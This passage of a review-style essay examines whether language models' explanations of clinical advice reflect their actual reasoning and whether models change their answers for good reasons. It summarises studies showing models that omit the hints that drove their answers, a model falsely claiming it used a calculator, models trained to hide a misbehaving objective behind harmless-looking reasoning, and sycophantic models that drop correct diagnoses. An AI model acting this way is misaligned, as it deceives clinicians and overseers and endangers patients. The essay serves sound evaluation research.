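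Another test is to cut or edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model's explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12 includes the step "144 = 12 × 12". When researchers deleted that step, the model still answered 12. It may have memorised the answer, or reached it in several ways at once. If the answer does change, the model may only be reacting to the odd input, as image models may when pixels are painted over in tests of saliency maps.

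The most direct test compares a model's stated reasons with its internal activity. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku did arithmetic. When it needed the square root of 0.64, its activity matched the steps it wrote. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and its activity suggested that it had guessed. In a third case, the prompt proposed a final answer of 4, and the model worked backwards to find an intermediate value that would give that answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that models can also settle on what they will write before writing any of it.

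This last method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies rarely give to outsiders. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, found no clinical study that had used it. The medical evidence therefore comes from changing a model's input and observing how its output changes.

### Whether the findings a model cites affect its answer

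Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compared the findings that models cited with the findings that changed their answers. They took 30 questions about invented patients from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. For each finding in a question, they had a language model rewrite the question without it, and then collected 50 answers to each version. The effect of removing a finding C from question x is

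CE(x, C) = Σ over answers y of P′(y) · log [ P′(y) / P(y) ]

where P(y) is how often the model gives answer y to the original question and P′(y) is how often it does so without the finding. If nothing changes, the effect is zero. If a model recommends monitoring in 80% of its answers, and in 50% once the old bleed is gone, the effect is about 0.22. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across findings, between these effects and how often the explanations present each finding as an influence. A score of 1 would mean that the two match perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

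GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, so the ranking of the models means little, but no model's central estimate is close to 1.

In one question, a 19-year-old collapses at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, and is alert when she arrives at the hospital. She insists that she is fat and refuses fluids and meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment. These are some of the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

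| Finding | Effect of removing it | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A physician who wanted to check this advice would look again at the vital signs. She would have no reason to check whether the patient was alert, although alertness affected the answer more than any other finding in the question.

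Later studies counted how often removing a cited finding changed the answer outright. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each reasoning step had to quote the part of the question it relied on, and the researchers blacked out one quoted part at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six other models with 150 questions, and 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

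These low figures are not as bad as they look, because a good diagnosis often has more support than it needs. If a colleague cites a clot on the scan, breathlessness and a fast heartbeat, removing the heartbeat should not change the diagnosis, even though the colleague may have considered it. This could also explain why cited concepts mattered less often when the answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%), a result Bolla and colleagues find paradoxical. They suspect that models take shortcuts to right answers and justify them afterwards, but right answers probably also have more findings in their favour, so removing one is less likely to change them.

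Afolabi and colleagues add that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong, and they take this as a sign of rationalisation. The two rates are based on very different numbers of answers, since ChatGPT-5 started with 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. Its accuracy fell by 2 points overall.

Bolla and colleagues also report that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts also overlapped by only 3% to 13%. Some of the mismatch between models may therefore come from wording, which would make it a less serious warning to a hospital that uses one model to check another.

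### Whether explanations mention misleading hints

The evidence from planted hints is harder to dismiss. Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. The researchers detected mentions by searching for typical phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones. Always putting the right answer in position B, a trick that worked on models in 2023, had almost no effect on these three.

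Models vary a great deal in how often their reasoning acknowledges misleading hints. In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried seven kinds of misleading hint on 1,804 medical questions. GPT-4o's reasoning acknowledged the hints 20% to 30% of the time, while QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, did so up to 84% of the time. The average rate was below 10% for two kinds of hint, one of which referred to the model's own earlier response and rarely changed the answer. The paper's formula counts only cases where the model both switched to the hinted answer and acknowledged the hint, so a hint that models seldom follow would score low even if they always acknowledged following it.

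Patients' records contain lines similar to an artificial "the answer is B" added to an exam question. For example, a mistaken diagnosis can pass from one progress note to the next until it reads like established history. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of misleading sentence on 8,627 questions. One was an invented clinical claim in favour of a wrong option, and the other just asserted that the option was right.

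The bare assertion misled all three models more often than the invented claim did. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after an invented claim and 49% after an assertion. The rates were 43% and 62% for gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, and 63% and 73% for a small DeepSeek model. An assertion from an authority made GPT-5.4 71 percentage points more likely to choose the endorsed option, while one from the patient made it only 4 points more likely. The night doctor's plan in Dr. Parker's record is the more dangerous kind of assertion because it comes from a professional.

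Linzmayer and Elhadad then checked 1,153 of the questions to see whether the models' reasoning traces and replies mentioned the sentence. The reasoning traces left it out in only 2% to 19% of cases. The replies left out the invented claim in 10% to 54% of cases and the bare assertion, which misled the models most, in 73% to 93%. GPT-5.4 had adopted the wrong answer in 61% of the cases where its reply did not mention the assertion.

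This gap between trace and reply also occurs outside medicine. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 hint-influenced answers to general questions from 12 open models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its trace, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither the trace nor the reply.

A trace is therefore much better evidence than a reply, but physicians usually see only the reply. Linzmayer and Elhadad asked another language model to pick out the misled answers. Given an open model's traces and a description of what to look for, it caught 78% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the other answers. When it read replies instead, it never caught more than 32%. The companies behind the leading models withhold the full traces, so a hospital that buys one of these models cannot use them to check for misled answers.

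### What an unmentioned hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit a hint and still be faithful in what it includes, since any short text leaves out most of what happened in a model. They tested three small open models on general reasoning questions, and the hint test labelled at least 80% of the explanations unfaithful. Other tests contradicted many of these labels. For some models, at least one step affected the answer in more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations they could test.

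Zaman and Srivastava also let the models make repeated attempts. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from Google's Gemma model mentioned it was close to 90%. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But the figure is less reassuring for Dr. Parker, who reads only one explanation. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time. More attempts hardly helped when the hints were hidden in formatting or metadata.

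Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 reasoning traces in which a small DeepSeek model had reached the wrong answer without mentioning a misleading sentence added to the question. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the first part to the original question without that sentence, and let the model finish. About a third of the trace was typically enough to make the wrong answer as likely as not when the sentence was an invented clinical claim, and nearly three quarters when it was a bare assertion. The written steps had therefore carried the sentence's influence to the answer, even though they never mentioned it.

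A stated reason must have played a part in the advice, but the explanation need not list every cause. A colleague who truthfully cites the danger of a second clot meets this condition, even without mentioning that the night doctor had already suggested the full dose. But Dr. Parker would want to know about the suggestion, because she would then give the colleague's agreement less weight. An explanation can fail her by citing things that made no difference or by leaving out something that would change how she takes the advice. The hint tests mostly reveal the second kind of failure.

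### Whether physicians report their reasons any better

People are often wrong about why they chose something. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. When asked whether position had mattered, nearly all said no. In experiments on "choice blindness" by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph of the other one. Most didn't notice, and they explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected.

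The evidence about physicians is more indirect. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* compared physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses early in a case with physicians who did not. Those who saw the list later rated new information as about 0.4 points more supportive of their first diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect is small and concerns how physicians weighed evidence, not whether they could report what had influenced them. In Clancey's work with MYCIN, physicians struggled to justify rules they followed every day, which suggests that their accounts of their own reasoning are at best incomplete.

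So it would be unfair to reject a language model because its explanations are sometimes rationalisations. Barez and colleagues still think faithfulness is a reasonable demand, for three reasons. First, other people can check a professional's account against documents and qualifications. Second, training can teach a model to keep its real objective out of its written reasoning. In one experiment, researchers rewarded models for harmless-looking reasoning, and the models learned to produce it while still misbehaving. Third, researchers may examine the inside of a model in ways that would not be permitted with a physician.

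The argument from training is the most convincing. A physician may rationalise, but only the model has been adjusted until its explanations pleased a grader. The argument from documents is weaker, because a hospital can also check a model's claims against the patient's record. Looking inside a model is of little use to a hospital until someone has done it for medical advice.

Rationalising by a model also differs from rationalising by physicians in scale. Two physicians who rationalise will often have different habits and blind spots, which is partly why a second opinion helps. But if a thousand hospitals use the same model and it follows whatever plan is in the notes, it will make the same mistake in all of them and give a different sensible argument for it each time.

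### Whether a sound argument needs a true history

A mathematical proof is valid however someone found it. Philosophers of science, following Hans Reichenbach, distinguish how someone came to an idea (the context of discovery) from what supports it (the context of justification). On this view, the danger of a second clot supports the full dose if the danger is real and outweighs the alternatives, whether or not it led the model to recommend that dose. Barez and colleagues describe a similar defence of chain-of-thought, in which a model copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but justifies it with textbook medicine. A physician can check the textbook argument and be right to accept it.

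A reason seems able to support a conclusion that it did not cause, and Dr. Parker may learn something useful from an argument that the model added after reaching its answer.

But medical arguments are rarely proofs. A valid proof holds whatever else is true, whereas a good argument for anticoagulation fails if the patient bled last week, so its strength depends on what it leaves out. If an adviser has weighed all the evidence, a short list of the considerations that decided the matter can summarize a long deliberation. If the adviser started with the answer and looked for support, like the rhetorician that Lim and colleagues describe, Dr. Parker would have to weigh the evidence herself.

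As an invented example, suppose Dr. Parker thinks the full dose is as likely to be right as monitoring. A careful adviser argues for the full dose in 90% of the cases where it is right and in 20% of those where it is wrong. Hearing this adviser argue for the full dose should raise her confidence in it from 50% to about 82%. Another adviser argues equally well for whatever plan is in the notes. The quality of that adviser's argument should not change her confidence, although learning which plan is in the notes, or a fact she had overlooked, still could.

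If the model's stated reasons didn't produce its answer, Dr. Parker also can't use them to predict its next mistake. Bolla and colleagues compare such a model to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well on exams until a case depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing. A teacher who knew about the rule could foresee that failure, but not one who had heard only the student's polished explanations. Similarly, if the advice came from the clot risk the model cites, Dr. Parker can expect it to change for a patient whose bleeding risk is much higher. If it came from the plan in the notes, it will be wrong whenever the plan is wrong, and the model's argument will look just as good.

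She could also mistake a copy of the night doctor's plan for independent support for it.

Whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer matters less the more of them the physician can check. If the stated reason is that the scan shows two clots rather than one, Dr. Parker can look at the scan, and it doesn't matter how the model arrived at that reason. But when the stated reason is that the danger of a clot outweighs that of a bleed, she is relying on a weighing that may never have taken place.

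She can at least test her suspicion about the plan by deleting the night doctor's line, asking again several times, and seeing whether the model still recommends the full dose. If it switches to monitoring, the argument about fatal clots was not enough to produce the advice. If it still recommends the full dose, she has ruled out one hidden cause, but she could test for it only because she already suspected it.

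## Whether a language model changes its advice for good reasons

Dr. Parker can also argue with the model. Suppose she objects that it compared her patient with the wrong group, and the model replies that she is right and recommends monitoring instead. This seems to contradict Kempt and Nagel, who denied that a machine could respond to a physician's reasons, but the model might have switched just as readily if she had given it a silly reason.

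Reason-responsiveness is the degree to which an adviser changes its conclusion when given a good argument and keeps it when given a bad one. Measuring it takes two rates:

Correction rate = wrong answers that a valid argument corrects ÷ wrong answers challenged with a valid argument

Overturn rate = right answers that a bad argument overturns ÷ right answers challenged with a bad argument

An ideal adviser would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. A program that ignores everything the physician types scores 0% on both, and one that always gives way scores 100% on both. Much of the research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users whether or not they are right, measures only how often models abandon right answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

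### Arguments compared with rank

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, measured both rates and separated the effect of a clinician's argument from the effect of the clinician's rank. They used 308 exam-style questions, each with five options, about common clinical situations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first answered alone and got 216 right and 92 wrong. A simulated physician then told it that it was wrong and named another option.

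When GPT-4o had answered a question incorrectly, the physician named the correct option and argued for it using the explanation that came with the question. When GPT-4o had answered correctly, the physician named each of the four wrong options in separate trials and gave a fabricated argument for it. Zhu and colleagues produced these arguments by telling GPT-4o that the wrong option was correct and asking it to justify that option.

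| What the physician added to the named answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6% | 1.2% |
| Rank | 28.3% | 3.8% |
| An argument | 93.5% | 31.2% |
| An argument and rank | 97.8% | 38.7% |

GPT-4o responded far more strongly to arguments than to rank, but it was poor at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. Adding an argument made it correct wrong answers about 5 times as often and abandon right answers 26 times as often. It also changed its answers in response to arguments it had written itself.

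Rank still affected how GPT-4o responded to a good argument. In a separate test, GPT-4o corrected 58.0% of its wrong answers when a medical student gave a valid argument and 89.8% when a specialist gave the same one. The physician's country made a small difference too. GPT-4o adopted a conflicting answer 6.4% of the time when it came from an American physician and 4.3% when it came from a Cameroonian one.

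Zhu and colleagues report how the influence of arguments compares with that of rank only for GPT-4o. They tested two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, on other kinds of influence. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a conflicting answer 3.5% of the time when it came from a medical student and 14.4% when it came from a specialist. For Qwen3.7-plus, the figures were 3.1% and 5.8%.

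A physician's claimed record had a larger effect. In one test, the prompt stated that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases and the model wrong in all nine. Claude Sonnet 5 then corrected 69.5% of its wrong answers and gave up 11.1% of its right ones, compared with 32.2% and 1.6% when the prompt mentioned no record. Some extra deference is reasonable, because a record is evidence about whom to believe. But it is not a reason about this patient, and the prompt's statement was the model's only evidence of the record.

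The effect of the number of physicians who disagree is harder to defend. When three physicians said they disagreed, without naming another diagnosis or giving a reason, Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 39.8% of its correct answers and Qwen3.7-plus abandoned 28.5%. When only one physician did so, each model abandoned less than 3%. When the prompt added that the current guideline supported the model's original answer, the losses fell below 1%, although neither model checked the guideline.

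### When the physician's opinion comes first

A model can also adopt a physician's opinion without being given an argument for it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models in 21 settings, which differed mainly in how much a model reasoned before answering. Each model listed possible diagnoses and next steps 20 times per case under each of three conditions.

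In one condition the model received only the case. In another it also received an expert's list, which included the right diagnosis. In the third it received the case with a misleading list, which left out the right diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced clinician might take. When the model received a clinician's list, it was instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

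With the expert's list, the models included the right diagnosis in their own lists more often in all 21 settings, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. With the misleading list, they included the right diagnosis less often, by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 settings. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while the rate for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, did not fall at its high reasoning setting.

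Lopez and colleagues point out that some of the gain must come from copying, since the model had just read the right diagnosis. The loss is more informative about the models, because GPT-4o often dropped a right diagnosis it would otherwise have listed, even though nothing in the misleading list was evidence against it.

The copying is clearer in the next steps. The models listed at least three of the same next steps as the expert in 20.3% of runs without the expert's list and in 53.8% with it. GPT-4o behaved similarly with notes that real clinicians wrote during the Tool to Teammate trial. The share of runs with at least three diagnoses in common rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

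Clinicians graded 246 of the misleading next steps by the harm they could do, and the models repeated some that could kill a patient. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1%. A physician who can notice when a model says "you're right" may not notice when her own bad idea comes back as an item in the model's independent plan.

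### Conformist and dogmatic models

If the right diagnosis was on a model's list, Lopez and colleagues then asked the model to choose a final diagnosis from that list. A simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. In both cases, the clinician gave five supporting points that fitted the case.

| Model | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Right diagnoses overturned |
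|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

Lopez and colleagues call the models at the top conformist and those at the bottom dogmatic. Longer reasoning mostly made GPT-5 and Qwen3-80B harder to persuade, whether the argument was good or bad, rather than better at judging arguments. GPT-5 became much better at resisting bad arguments, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of the good ones.

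GPT-4o gave up 97% of its right answers in the test by Lopez and colleagues and 31% in the test by Zhu and colleagues, so a model's overturn rate depends on the test. The case records are harder than exam questions, and Lopez and colleagues chose wrong diagnoses that the experts discussing each case had found difficult to dismiss, so a sensible colleague might also have given way in some cases.

Weaker challenges are therefore a fairer test. When the clinician argued for a diagnosis that only a beginner would consider, GPT-4o switched 78.5% of the time, and LLaMA-3.3-70B almost always switched. In the other 20 settings, including GPT-4o's, models switched less often for weak diagnoses than for plausible ones, so they respond to the merits of a challenge to some extent, though some respond far too little.

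Supporting points made one model more likely to accept a clinician's wrong diagnosis and another less likely. GPT-5 without reasoning switched to the wrong diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave supporting points and 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched 42.9% of the time with supporting points and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine stated reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgement, though they did not test this.

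*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in 1.2 million trials with five open models. When a user challenged a right answer with a false claim, the models gave way 8.7% of the time if the user cited nothing and 5.7% if the user cited several invented sources. When the false claim was already in the opening question, invented sources instead raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1%. The models' reasoning traces showed closer scrutiny of the sources when they came after an answer. The invented sources were citations rather than arguments about a patient, which may explain why their effect differed so much from that of the fabrications that persuaded GPT-4o.

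### Disagreement without a reason

When a physician simply says "I don't think so", a model should ideally check its work, then drop wrong answers and keep right ones. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, found nearly the opposite when they challenged ten models with four rounds of doubt and anecdote. On research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. Part of this pattern may come from models that answered "maybe" and did not change their answer, which the paper also reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that abandoned a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

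*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, with reasoning switched off, on 1,391 cases. A simulated patient read the model's diagnosis and objected three times without adding any medical information. When the patient expressed only mild doubt, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average.

The two newest models in that study, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, were somewhat selective about which patient claims they accepted. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations, while Google's older Gemma-3-27B accepted it half the time. But when the patient insisted on a plausible wrong diagnosis, both newer models lost about 12 points of accuracy on exam questions. They often switched to a third diagnosis that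 nobody had proposed rather than to the patient's.

Sometimes the right second opinion is that the evidence fits none of the proposed diagnoses, but models are bad at sticking to that answer. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), Guo, Yan and colleagues let 17 models answer "none of the above" and then suggested a diagnosis. Models that abandoned their first answer often switched to right and wrong suggestions at almost the same rate, which reached 50%. If such a model declined to diagnose and then accepted a physician's suggestion, the physician would learn little from its agreement.

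### The same diagnosis from clinicians and neighbours

In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's response to an opinion depends on who holds it. They gave seven models the findings of 1,035 cases in stages and asked for a diagnosis. They then told each model that other people favoured a particular wrong diagnosis, and asked it to reconsider. These people were either experienced clinicians who had reviewed the case independently or neighbours with no medical training.

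The clinicians' advice made all seven models less accurate, by between 4.6 and 38.2 percentage points. GPT-5-mini was right in 72.8% of cases after the neighbours' advice, about the same as with no advice, and in 58.7% after the clinicians'. Med42-70B, a model trained for medicine, fell from 58.3% to 20.1%. The two messages differed in wording as well as source, so Fang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini again, changing only the description of the source. The gap shrank from 14 points to 7.

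It is reasonable for a model to give more weight to clinicians' opinions than to neighbours'. Fang and colleagues cite research linking the pooled diagnoses of several physicians to higher accuracy, and Bjerring and Busch's argument for deferring to a more accurate system also applies to a model given the opinions of more accurate physicians. But some models changed their answers too much. Med42-70B lost almost two thirds of its accuracy without being given a new finding or an argument.

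GPT-5-mini's answers also changed with the number of clinicians who supported a diagnosis. It was right 62.4% of the time when one of five clinicians supported the right diagnosis, and 90.0% of the time when four did. If Dr. Parker mentions that two colleagues also prefer monitoring, she may sway a model like this without giving any reason to think monitoring is safer.

Medical training did not make the models less likely to follow clinicians' mistakes. On three of the five sets of cases, all four medical models showed a larger gap between their responses to clinicians and to neighbours than any of the three general models. Manoranjan and colleagues found that medical training did help when the mistake came from a patient. In conversations about a plausible wrong belief, MedGemma-27B changed its diagnosis 48.3% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the general model it was built from. Perhaps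 training on medical texts makes a model more likely to accept what clinicians say, as well as improving its medical knowledge, though neither study tested this.

### What agreement after a discussion is worth

Suppose Dr. Parker and a model disagree, and she thinks each is equally likely to be right. She argues for her view and the model gives way. The chance that she was right is then

correction rate ÷ (correction rate + overturn rate)

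because the model gives way at the first rate if she is right and at the second if she is wrong. The results from Lopez and colleagues give the following figures. They come from diagnoses with known answers, so they only illustrate her situation.

| Model | Chance she is right if the model gives way | Chance she is right if it holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | Close to 0% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 65% | 20% |
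| GPT-5, high reasoning | 81% | 44% |

When a physician objects to GPT-4o's advice, its agreement is almost no evidence that she is right, because it would have agreed anyway. Its rare refusals would be a serious warning that she may be wrong. GPT-5 at high reasoning usually refuses good arguments as well as bad ones, so a refusal should barely lower her confidence, but its agreement is useful evidence that her objection is good. If she doesn't know which kind of model she is using, she can't tell how much its answer should change her confidence in her objection.

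Agreement is worth even less if the physician gave her opinion in the first message, since the model may have copied it. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, the physician makes a diagnosis before consulting the system. With a language model, she also has to keep that diagnosis out of the prompt. For conformist models, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's independent list before sharing any human reasoning. They would use dogmatic models for a separate second opinion, not for discussion.

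Dr. Parker could run a rough test by opening two fresh conversations and arguing for monitoring in one and for the full dose in the other. If the model ends up agreeing with her in both, she should ignore its agreement.

### Remedies

Lopez and colleagues tried telling models to expect mistakes. In one version, the instructions described the user as an inexperienced clinician, and in another, the clinician's notes began with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning". With either version, GPT-5 without reasoning regained the 10.4 points it had lost when given the misleading list, and the expert's list remained as helpful as before. The instructions also greatly reduced the number of mildly and moderately harmful steps that models repeated, but they did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal ones.

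These instructions make the model trust the physician less, but they don't necessarily make it better at judging her reasons. Lopez and colleagues tested them on lists of diagnoses, not in the staged arguments, so the instructions might also lead a model to dismiss good objections. This is a real risk because GPT-4o responded poorly to medical students' valid arguments.

A hospital could also run the model many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half the runs. Across the 21 settings, models repeated an average of 32.1% of potentially fatal steps without this filter and 5.3% with it. The filter also discarded about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps.

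Training can make a language model hold to its answers extremely firmly. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small LLaMA model on examples of right answers that withstood pressure. The share of its right answers that survived three rounds of pressure rose from 1.6% to 99.8%. But models trained this way accepted valid corrections to only 59.7% of their wrong answers. Another training method raised that figure to 98.0% but left the models much easier to talk out of right answers. Before hospitals believe that a supplier has fixed sycophancy, they should ask how often the model keeps its right answers under pressure and how often it accepts valid corrections.

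### Deference among physicians

People in hospitals also defer to authority. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger telephoned nurses, said he was a doctor and ordered twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Of 22 nurses, 21 were ready to give it. Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug and let the nurses talk to colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. The nurses seem to have refused more often because they knew the drug and could discuss the order.

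These were nurses who received orders, not physicians who weighed arguments. For physicians, Fang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, in which inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate. Neither result includes a correction rate or an overturn rate, and none of the studies of language models put the same arguments to physicians. It is therefore too early to conclude that GPT-4o defers more than a junior doctor does when the head of the department disagrees.

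Deference is nevertheless more dangerous in a model in one respect. A junior doctor usually knows who the senior colleague is and whether that colleague has examined the patient, but the models in these experiments had only the user's own claims to rely on. In the trials by Ping and colleagues, the odds that a model would abandon a right answer were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user claimed to be a layperson.

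### How much of the original claim survives

Language models can respond to reasons. GPT-4o corrected almost all of its mistakes on exam questions when given a valid argument, and nearly every model that Lopez and colleagues tested accepted a wrong diagnosis less often when the argument for it was weaker. The claim that machines do not respond to reasons still holds for PE-TER, which has no way to take in an objection to its comparison group.

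Far fewer models respond well to reasons. GPT-4o, LLaMA-3.3-70B and Qwen3-80B without reasoning accepted both good and bad arguments so readily that they resemble the adjustable controls Kempt and Nagel warned about. Qwen3-80B and GPT-5 with reasoning come closer to the original claim, because they rejected most valid corrections. GPT-5 without reasoning falls in between, since it usually accepted good arguments but also accepted nearly half of the bad ones.

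Less is known about newer models. The studies of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna measured how the models react to doubt, rank and numbers, but not how often they correct a mistake when given a sound medical argument. None of the studies included the most capable models available at the end of 2026.

All of these experiments also scored the models against a known right answer. Dr. Parker's dispute is partly about how much a bleed matters compared with a clot, and about a patient who fears bleeding. There is no answer key for whether a model should change its advice in response to her objection, so a good score on diagnostic questions would not show that it had weighed her point properly.

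## Experiments with physicians who receive explained advice

Even a sound argument from a model is useful to Dr. Parker only if it helps her decide well. Researchers have studied this by giving physicians cases with known answers and AI advice that is sometimes wrong. An explanation that bears on the diagnosis should help a physician tell good advice from bad, so these experiments test medical relevance, but only indirectly. Most give physicians no way to object to the advice, and none examines who is accountable for it.

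### Two measures of reliance

Suppose Dr. Parker takes a spot on a scan for an artefact, while a system reports a clot. If there is a clot, a good explanation should lead her to change her mind. If there is none, it should help her notice the system's mistake. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measure these two effects separately, using definitions from Schemmer and colleagues:

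Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the physician replaces with the system's right answer ÷ wrong first answers where the system is right

Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the physician keeps ÷ right first answers where the system is wrong

The ideal score is 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A physician who always follows the system scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, shows up as a high score on the first and a low score on the second.

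Overall accuracy can hide this bias. Suppose that in 100 cases the physician and the system are both right in 70, only the system is right in 20, only the physician is right in 5, and both are wrong in 5. A physician who follows all the advice gets 90 cases right, while one who rejects all the wrong advice but accepts only half of the helpful advice gets 85. If a system is more accurate than its users, an explanation can therefore improve their results just by making them follow the advice more often, whether or not it is right.

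### Explanations of images

The best-known experiment on wrong advice is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The clinicians saw two cases without AI predictions and six with them. In three of those six, the predictions came from deliberately biased models. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions that had influenced each prediction.

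The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, in areas outside the lungs. A clinician who understood the map had a good reason to ignore the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard models raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The maps may have helped a little, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with effects ranging from a small harm to a benefit of about 7 points.

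These heat maps showed the fault, so making them more faithful to the model would not have solved the problem on its own. Clinicians may not have realised that a bright patch over a bone meant the model was relying on the bone. This is a problem for the American legal test, which relies on professionals to check the basis of the software's advice. However, the experiment could not show whether a sentence such as "I think this is pneumonia because the patient is over 80" would have alerted the clinicians.

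Adding heat maps to ordinary, mostly correct advice also seems to help little. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. Only the improvement from adding the prediction was significant. The review rated just eight of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias.

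Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, compared three other kinds of explanation with 121 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. Each participant first judged four patients using the Modified Centor Score, which adds points for age and for signs such as fever and swollen neck glands. They then judged four more using what looked like an AI system that analysed photographs of the throat. Depending on the group, the system showed its accuracy figures, a feature attribution for signs such as redness and pus, or photographs of similar throats.

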